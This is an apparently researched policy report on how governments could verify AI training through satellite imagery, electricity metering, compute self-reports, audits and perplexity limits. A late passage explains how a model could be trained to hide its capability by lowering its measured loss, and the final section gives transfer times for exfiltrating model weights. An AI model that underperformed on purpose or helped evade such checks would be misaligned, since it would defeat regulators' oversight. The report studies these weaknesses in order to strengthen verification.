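Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and that detection gets much harder below that. Detection depends on large cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW and look out of place on a small building. A data centre with 10,000 H100s might cover only 2,000 square metres, and just 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

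A 1 MW data centre is more likely to use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 0.1 MW data centre fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

There is little direct evidence for the 10 MW limit. It comes from software by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

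Finding a data centre in a whole country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. If the software searched a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have to sort through 10,000 false alarms, while the world may have only about a thousand data centres above 10 MW. This helps to explain why FAS doubts that analysts could find even very large sites without already knowing where to look.

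Lowering the size limit also increases the number of real data centres to check. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low, because it leaves out many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves, and it predates most of the current building boom. Inspectors could plausibly visit a thousand sites, but visiting 30,000 to find out which ones do AI training would take a far larger organisation.

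The sizes matter because some proposed rules would apply to quite small training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements. Four would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table applies the earlier worked example to runs of each size, again assuming H100s and 90 days of training.

| Size of run | H100s needed | Power | Likely cooling |
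|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 321,500 | 420 MW | Long rows of towers or chillers |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,150 | 42 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,215 | 4 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.4 MW | Small chillers or air conditioning |

A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs only about 4 MW, well below the size at which satellite detection is reliable. If the developer spread the run over a year, 1 MW would be enough. These figures also apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site, and deliberate concealment could make even much larger data centres hard to find. A utility might still have a record of the electricity use, but many other kinds of customer could also draw a steady 4 MW.

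## Measuring electricity and telling training from other work

A utility's bills show how much electricity a data centre uses, but not whether its computers are training a model, answering chatbot users or running a bank's accounts. A government that wants to oversee AI through its electricity use needs to know both. Ordinary meters can measure how much power a site uses, but finding out what the power is used for requires a meter that takes readings much more often.

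### What governments collect

The American government still relies on models for its national figures on data centre electricity use. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, start from expected shipments of computing equipment, estimate how much electricity each device will use in a year and add the electricity needed for cooling. They project that data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The projection helps people plan power stations, but an inspector couldn't use it to check a count of chips, because the model derives electricity use from a count of equipment.

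Companies publish little data on how much electricity their AI work uses. Maksimov's *Information Is Power* cites a 2024 review of thirteen major operators, which found that only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's. Amazon's total, for example, could include electricity used by its grocery shops.

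The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, began asking operators directly in March 2026. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one site. The voluntary pilot survey covered energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA said it would run a second round of pilots in at least three more states by the end of September, and then develop a mandatory national survey.

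On 27 November EIA proposed Form EIA-872, a national survey of every data centre whose computing equipment is designed for at least 1 MW. Operators would file once a year, starting in 2027 with figures for 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 filers and a total cost to them of about $1.16 million, or roughly $830 each. The 1 MW threshold is well below the roughly 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

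The survey is not yet final, and the public can comment until 26 January 2027. The notice doesn't say whether filing would be mandatory, although EIA told Warren it would be. No results from the pilots had appeared by late November, so outsiders didn't know how many of the 196 companies had answered.

EIA would publish only totals, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law also limits the data to statistical purposes, so an AI regulator couldn't use the forms to choose which sites to inspect. The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in late October, would make EIA publish information about existing and planned data centres. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* that operators would have to disclose who owns a site and how much energy and water it uses, or face fines of up to $1 million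 a day.

### Grid connection records

Before a data centre connects to the grid, its developer tells the utility the most power it will need, so that the utility can build the necessary lines and substations. Maksimov points out that this peak figure doesn't show how the site's demand changes from hour to hour or second to second. The figure may also be for a site that never gets built. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, reports that in October the Energy Department called for a way to track continuously whether projects start up, shrink or fall through.

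Grid operators have their own reasons to want better records. In Virginia, voltage fluctuations once caused 60 data centres to switch to their own generators, and the sudden surplus of electricity forced power plants to cut output quickly. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid, issued its highest level of alert about data centres. The first action it urged was to collect detailed information about them.

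In July, PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, proposed a registry of large electricity users. Under the plan, it could cut their power during shortages (Aton, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, 2026). Federal regulators have since approved a rule requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry of this kind, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*, 2026).

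For AI oversight, a registry like this has an advantage over EIA's survey because the information comes from the utility, which has less reason than the data centre's owner to leave anything out. The utility or grid operator can also physically limit the supply. But the 42 MW site in the worked example, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, would be too small to appear in the registry.

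### Europe's reporting duty

Under a 2023 directive, the European Union requires data centres with a power demand above 500 kilowatts to report on their energy use, and the European Commission later set out common definitions for what they report. In the first round, about 770 of the more than 2,000 sites that should have reported did so, or roughly 36%, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Green Web Foundation, which studies the environmental impact of the internet, knew of no penalty for failing to report.

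Some data centres were missing from the database deliberately. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-centre operators, says several large cloud companies refused to report and told their landlords not to report any building where they were the only tenant. The Commission had assured operators that the database was confidential, but the Netherlands had published all its 2024 forms, and operators feared other countries would follow. The missing sites therefore probably include many of the large ones that matter most for AI.

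Keeping data confidential may bring in more honest reports, but it stops outsiders from checking them against satellite images or permits. The European Commission currently publishes only totals. In September 2026 it proposed a rating scheme that would publish information about individual sites above 500 kW, with the first labels due in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

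### Gas plants behind the meter

A site that generates all its own electricity doesn't appear in a utility's electricity records. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes how developers tired of waiting for grid connections are planning their own gas-fired plants. Building and running every such plant announced in the United States would add emissions equal to 10% of the country's power-sector emissions in 2025. Developers intend to use many of the plants only until they can connect to the grid, but BloombergNEF thinks it may be profitable to keep them running.

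On-site generation makes electricity harder to track, but a gas plant leaves other records. If its turbines were 40% efficient, a 42 MW site would burn roughly 240,000 cubic metres of gas a day. That much gas would normally come through a pipeline, and the seller would meter it. American officials may also have an air-quality permit on file for the turbines. A government that collected figures only from electricity companies would miss on-site generation, so it matters that EIA's pilots asked about it.

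A regulator would learn little about AI from even a complete and accurate annual figure. Running continuously, the 42 MW site would use about 370 gigawatt-hours in a year. Its owner could complete four runs of 10^26 FLOP or spend the year serving chatbot users, and the total could be much the same. The figure would also arrive after the year ended, too late to stop a run. Maksimov wants Congress to make operators report training and inference separately. That would help if they reported honestly, but a regulator would need some way to check.

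### Why training has a pulse

Training a large model repeats the same steps many times. The developer divides a batch of data among thousands of chips, and each chip calculates from its share how the model's weights should change. The chips then exchange results and update the weights before they all start the next batch. Any chip that finishes early waits for the slowest one. This is called synchronous training, and it makes the chips' power use rise and fall together.

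The chips draw the most power while they compute and about 30% less while they exchange results, according to the published measurements used for the model in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Each cycle takes about a second, and computing takes up 55–80% of it. At full use, the servers in the paper's worked example would draw about 34 MW, so their demand would drop by around 10 MW and recover roughly once a second. Grid engineers already treat such swings as a problem to manage.

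Inference lacks this shared rhythm. A model writes an answer one piece at a time, and the software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Users also send requests at irregular times, and each new prompt causes a short burst of computing before the answer begins. Power use still fluctuates, but over many frequencies instead of mainly at one.

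The difference is clearer with more chips. If the power use of 100 groups of chips rises and falls together, the total swings 100 times as far as one group's. If the groups fluctuate independently, their swings partly cancel, and the total typically swings only about ten times as far.

### A simulated test with a site meter

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether an inspector could find this pulse with one meter on a site's power supply. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated five-minute power readings. In half the simulations, a large training run took 90% of the site's peak AI power and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further.) In the other half, inference replaced the large run but the smaller jobs stayed.

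The frequency an inspector has to look for changes as a real training run speeds up and slows down. Overheating chips and congested network links can slow a run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. The researchers therefore borrowed a method, used in sonar and the search for gravitational waves, that follows a faint signal as its frequency drifts.

The method cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. It divides the frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second into 23 narrow bands, and measures how far each band stands out from the typical level in that frame. It then picks one band per frame so as to get the highest score:

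*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L* − Σ *J* ]

Here *N* is the number of frames, and *L* is how strongly the chosen band stands out, on a logarithmic scale. *J* is the number of bands that the path jumps from one frame to the next. A training pulse scores high because it stays strong and moves slowly. Inference also produces strong bands, but they appear in a different place each time, so a path that follows them makes many jumps, which lower its score. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

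The researchers set the threshold to give false alarms in 1% of simulations without the large run. At that threshold, the method detected every run whose rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those with the largest drift. These rates were within four percentage points of the best any method could achieve on the simulated data. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs, but only 59% of runs with slight drift and 23% of those with more drift.

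The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced detection just as much because it blends the high and low parts of the cycle into one number. Meters that filter out fast changes before recording would need about 3.4 readings a second. These rates are modest by engineering standards but much faster than those of an ordinary billing meter, which typically records every 15 minutes to an hour. A utility's existing billing records therefore can't be searched for the pulse later.

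A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate per period would raise about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining the evidence from many periods. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised only three. An operator can still hide training from the meter, but the simulations and small-scale experiments suggest that this is usually costly.

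### Measuring closer to the chip

Kimpson and colleagues cite two experiments on real AI chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings of power, memory use and activity once a second from the chips' built-in sensors, and identified undisguised training with 98.2% accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a fast probe around a chip's power cables, and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

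| Where the measurement is made | Readings | Result | Who controls the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the chip | One a second | 98.2% accuracy on real chips | The operator |
| On the chip's supply cable | About 10 million a second | 97% accuracy on real chips | An inspector with access to the server |
| On the site's power supply | At least two a second | At least 96% of runs detected, with 1% false alarms, in simulation | An inspector with access to the site |
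| At the utility's billing meter | Typically one every 15 minutes to an hour | Total electricity only | The utility |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Accuracy depends on the mix of jobs in the test, whereas Kimpson and colleagues fixed the false-alarm rate and counted how many runs they detected. Their result is also weaker evidence, despite the similar figure, because it comes from simulated data.

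The practical differences matter more. An operator controls the chips and could alter their sensors' readings. A probe on the supply cable avoids that problem, but covering every chip in the worked example would take more than 32,000 probes, inside servers that the owner may not want anyone to open. A single site meter could cover all the chips and would be easier to protect from tampering. Companies should also find it easier to accept, because it would reveal nothing directly about the model's weights or training data.

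### How far to trust the simulation

The pulse itself is well established. The simulation takes the pulse's speed and depth from an earlier model by Ko and Zhu (2025), which is based on published measurements of chips and data centres. They say the model's output resembles public power records and matches what data-centre engineers have seen, but they couldn't test it precisely because companies don't share site-level measurements.

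The simulated inference has less support. Kimpson and colleagues designed it from published accounts of how such systems work, and haven't compared it with real power readings. They made its fluctuations strong so that the test wouldn't be too easy. Still, the false-alarm rate depends on how power use fluctuates at a site where no training is happening, and a real site might differ from the simulation. An inspector would have to reset the threshold at each site, using readings taken when no training was running there.

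Power measurements from a single chip can't replace measurements of a whole data centre. When the researchers measured one Nvidia A100, the training rhythm changed its power by only about 0.4%, because a lone chip has no other chips to exchange results with. They plan a study with many chips and an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment. Until someone runs such a study, the 96% figure is a prediction of how well a site meter would work.

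Work other than training can also produce a steady rhythm. A company might run a model on a long list of test questions in identical batches, or set aside some servers only for reading users' prompts. A scientific program might repeat the same calculation about once a second. The A100 chip's own power management caused a slower pulse, at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, which is within the range the method searches. A pulse is therefore a good reason for an inspector to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that a company has broken a rule. The method would also miss asynchronous training, in which machines don't wait for one another.

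### Getting a meter into the building

The simulated inspector owns the meter, chooses how fast it reads and can tell if someone has tampered with it. A government could require companies at home to accept such a meter, perhaps as a condition of connecting to the grid, but it would need another state's consent to do the same abroad. 商傳媒 reports that NERC has asked federal regulators to approve reliability standards for data centres that draw at least 50 MW from high-voltage lines. Maksimov wants large users to give grid operators real-time consumption data. If operators installed fast meters for this purpose, an AI regulator might be able to use the readings, but the rules would have to allow it.

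Baker and colleagues suggest a different use for power meters in an international agreement. The operator would declare what its chips had been doing, and inspectors would rerun samples of that work on secure machines. The meters would help inspectors check that the declared jobs accounted for all the computing the site could have done. This could catch undeclared work even if its power draw doesn't pulse, but inspectors would need to predict how much power a given job should use. They would also need secure sensors and tamper-proof enclosures for the servers. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around such checks until researchers make substantial progress on these problems.

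Neither approach gives a precise measure of a training run's size. Smaller runs that a law allowed would also produce the pulse, and the electricity used puts only a loose limit on the amount of computing, partly because some chips do much more computing than others with the same power. To apply a compute threshold, a regulator would also need to know which chips the developer used, for how long and how efficiently. Most of that information is in the developer's own records.

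## What reports of training compute tell a regulator

A developer doesn't need a power meter to work out how much compute a training run took. It knows how large its model is and how much text went into it, and the usual estimate requires only those two numbers:

Training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. To predict a token, the computer multiplies each weight by another number and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations. Working out how each weight should change takes about four more.

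Meta published both numbers for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which the leading American developers seldom do now. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

- 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. At the chip speed in the earlier example, a run of this size would occupy about 12,200 H100s for 90 days.

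Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. For these models, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that lists the compute behind 13 models, counts only the weights active for each token. Meta has said that Llama 4 Behemoth uses 288 billion of its roughly 2 trillion weights at a time, so putting the total into the formula would overestimate the compute about sevenfold.

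The formula works best for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It works less well for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the high-scoring ones. Generating the attempts takes compute, as does adjusting the weights, and developers rarely publish how many attempts there were.

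### Checking the figure against chip-hours

A cloud company can estimate a customer's compute without knowing anything about the model. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out the calculation:

Compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model, which is enough to test the method.

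- At the full 990 trillion operations a second: 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP
- At 40% utilisation: 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP
- At 30% utilisation: 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The first formula's answer lies between the last two, so the methods agree fairly well. But someone who knew only the chip-hours could calculate little more than an upper limit. Here that limit is nearly three times the true figure and exceeds the 10^26 threshold in American laws, although the real run was far below it. The peak speed is also uncertain, because an H100 performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and a cloud company may not know which its customer used.

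### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

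The European Commission also sets a lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or images. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Developers may estimate compute from hardware or from the model's architecture, provided they keep a record of the method and the error is within 30%. A developer could therefore underestimate a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the permitted 30%, arrive at 8.4 × 10^24, and conclude that it did not have to notify the AI Office.

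Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that companies that modify someone else's model can become responsible for it too, but only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 4,000 H100s running for 90 days. Anyone who changed the model's behaviour with a few dozen chips would fall far below that threshold.

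California's law counts the compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law uses the same revenue test, and both states require developers to report serious safety incidents.

Revenue is much easier to check than compute. Companies already declare it to tax authorities and investors, accountants audit it, and customers' payments leave records at banks. But it is a poor guide to what a company is training. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours in the worked example, which would cost $140 million to $210 million at a rental rate of $2 to $3 an hour. A well-funded start-up could therefore cross the compute threshold before it had sold anything. The revenue test spares small companies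 paperwork, but it also eases the rules on start-ups like this one.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Measuring is harder than this suggests because developers do most of it. Ansari found that the EU, the US executive order and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on developers' own figures, and that none had set up an independent technical check.

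Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to follow up on developers' reports by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These fines deter false reports only if someone might detect them.

### What a Danish experiment found about self-reports

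Tax authorities have studied this problem with audits. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), by Henrik Kleven, Martin Knudsen and three other economists, describes an experiment they ran with the Danish tax authority on about 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and, for comparison, did not audit the rest.

Employers, banks and other institutions had already told the authority about roughly 95% of all income. Auditors found that taxpayers had failed to declare only about 0.3% of that income, but about 40% of the income that nobody else had reported. The following year, the authority sent letters to a random selection of taxpayers warning them that an audit was likely. They declared more of the income that nobody else had reported, but the letters had no effect on income that others had reported, which taxpayers were already declaring almost in full.

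The economists found that whether someone else had reported the income explained far more of the cheating than personal characteristics did. They found little sign that self-employed people are simply less honest than people who draw a salary. The 40% is probably too low, because auditors can't find every cash payment.

When an AI developer rents chips, the cloud company has its own record of the hours used. A regulator can check the developer's report against that record, much as a tax authority can check an employee's return against the employer's records. A developer that owns its data centres is more like a self-employed plumber, who has no employer to report their income. Google and Meta, two of the largest developers, train on their own machines, so there are fewer outside records of their training.

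Cloud companies may also report less reliably than employers. Employers have a reason to report wages in full because they deduct them from their own taxable profit. A cloud company gains nothing by reporting a valued customer, and some cloud companies have invested in the developers they serve, as Amazon has in Anthropic.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies tell BIS twice a year how much compute each customer used, with billing and utilisation records as evidence. Ansari notes that providers already collect most of the data this would need. But each provider sees only the compute it supplies. If a developer divided a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among four cloud companies, each would record only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have suggested that providers track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a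 threshold. This would catch some of these cases if someone combined the warnings from different providers.

A regulator could in principle ask for readings from the chips themselves, since H100s already contain counters that record the operations they perform. Ansari considers this the cheapest kind of metering but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because engineers designed the counters to find faults and the owner can access them through the chip's software.

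### Auditors

Outside audits are the other way to test a developer's figures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of the leading developers, with deep and secure access to information they don't publish. It gives a training compute figure as an example of a claim that auditors could verify. An auditor could check the model's size and token count against the logs of the training run, and the logs against chip purchases and electricity bills. A developer reporting a false figure would have to falsify several sets of records consistently to avoid detection, and other companies hold some of those records.

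Illinois has passed the first state law to require audits of AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Large frontier developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

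The companies hire the auditors themselves, which is a reason for caution. In Gujarat, in India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two other economists reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors routinely recorded emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a randomised trial, other factories were assigned an auditor at random, a central fund paid the fee, and inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI companies also have a strong incentive to report compute just below a threshold, so who appoints the auditor may matter as much as what the auditor can see.

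### Whether compute still tracks capability

An accurate report of training compute is useful only if compute indicates what a model can do. A fixed legal threshold becomes a less reliable guide to capability as methods and data improve, because developers can train equally capable models with less compute.

Scher and Thiergart cite a rate of improvement at which the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order, would need about 4 × 10^24 by October 2026, which is below both the EU and American thresholds.

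Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to find out where such gains in training efficiency come from. They took the best publicly known training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, or by a little less than half each year.

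That is slower than threefold a year, but the experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, and tested only published methods. The split may matter more to a regulator than the total, because most of the improvement in these experiments came from the datasets, and officials can count chips much more easily than they can judge a dataset.

Reinforcement learning has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many tests in one index and finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*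 finds that progress sped up on three of four measures but not on the fourth, possibly because that one allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes OpenAI as keeping up with its rivals while using an older base model (one that has only been through pretraining). An official who watched only for big new pretraining runs would have seen little activity at OpenAI, even as its products improved quickly. The reinforcement learning behind those improvements also uses compute, so California's rule should capture it as long as developers count it honestly.

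Thresholds based on training compute leave out inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions. A user can have a model attempt a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer, or let it reason for hours. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that works this way. The user pays for the extra computing with every question. That expense would matter to a company serving millions of customers, but it might not deter someone who wanted a single dangerous answer.

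Researchers disagree about whether rules should rely on training compute. Sara Hooker, whom Ansari cites, thinks the relation between compute and risk is too unstable to base rules on. Erben and colleagues would keep the EU's compute threshold but raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that governments were writing laws around pretraining just as it might be "hitting a wall" and developers were turning to reasoning. Developers did turn to reasoning, but pretraining has since sped up.

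Regulators have the strongest case for keeping compute thresholds when they use them only to decide which developers must answer more questions. A developer that spends $140 million or more on one training run can afford to answer them, and the questions can cover things that compute doesn't reveal. Using a threshold to decide which models are safe to release would be much harder to defend.

### OpenAI's falling loss

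On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published evidence on how quickly pretraining is improving. The figures measure how well 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict some of the company's own code that was not in their training data.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give a model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

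Loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the two rise and fall together, and people often use the names interchangeably.

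METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year at the old rate and would grow by 17% a year at the new one.

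The second line covers less than ten months, and the test text was small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend in the graph may come from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then in about March 2026 released a model that used two years of accumulated research at once. If gw is right, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and it should flatten.

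Other measures of capability don't show the same bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which would affect task scores but not the loss.

Reports of training compute could help to show why OpenAI's loss fell. A regulator who received compute figures would have seen the change coming if the loss fell because the company trained on far more chips, but the figures might have looked ordinary if it fell because of better data and methods. Raschka says he would like to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published one.

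### The dispute over perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should use perplexity to inform shared safety standards as well as to track progress. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring how AI behaves. They couldn't use better data and methods to stay within such a limit, as they could with a compute threshold, because these improvements lower a model's loss even if compute stays the same.

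Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks to using it as a limit (summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Second, developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. Third, a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

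The evidence for the first point is strong, and much of it comes from OpenAI's models. The table lists each model's pretraining loss and its score on the capability index that Anthropic uses, as oaoage reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, so a limit on loss would not have distinguished them, although their scores rose from 130 to 140.

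*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself had acknowledged, including that the measure leaves out advances after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Each company measures loss on its own code and may divide text into tokens differently. For now, outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall, but not the losses themselves.

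Gaming is the more awkward problem, because a company near a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and its loss is infinite because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Auditors would notice that immediately, but a milder version would work. If a developer trained a model to give a probability of one in a million to harmless tokens that make up 1% of the test text, the loss on each of those tokens would be 13.8, which would raise the average by about 0.13. That would hide ten months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace, or nearly six years at the earlier one.

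Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Even then, Larsen and colleagues expect disputes over what counts as cheating, since a company might have good reasons to change its training objective or its tokens. They also worry that companies under a limit would keep discovering better methods without using them, and that progress could jump if the limit lapsed or someone stole the methods.

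They still think the proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party applied it, and that developers could later add limits on other kinds of progress. Kaplan would rather combine several measures from the start, including how capable a model is overall, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people are worried about, but they are harder to define, and the developer would again do the measuring.

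Chip sellers, cloud companies and utilities all have some evidence of how much compute a developer used, but not of the model's loss. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared test for all the leading companies. To run it, an examiner would need access to each company's base model before release, when its weights are among the company's most closely guarded files.

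## Model weights: evidence from releases, copying and withdrawals

Developers guard their weights because one copy is enough to lose control of a model. Unlike stealing a chip, copying a file leaves the original in place and unchanged. Access logs and network records may show what happened, but the developer holds them.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. There are about a trillion of them. At one byte each they fill 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, and the time needed to copy them depends only on the connection:

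- At 100 megabits a second, a good home connection: 22 hours
- At 1 gigabit a second: 2.2 hours
- At 10 gigabits a second: 13 minutes

A developer can slow a thief by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it does this. At a cap of 10 megabits a second, the same file would take nine days to transfer, giving security staff a better chance of noticing.

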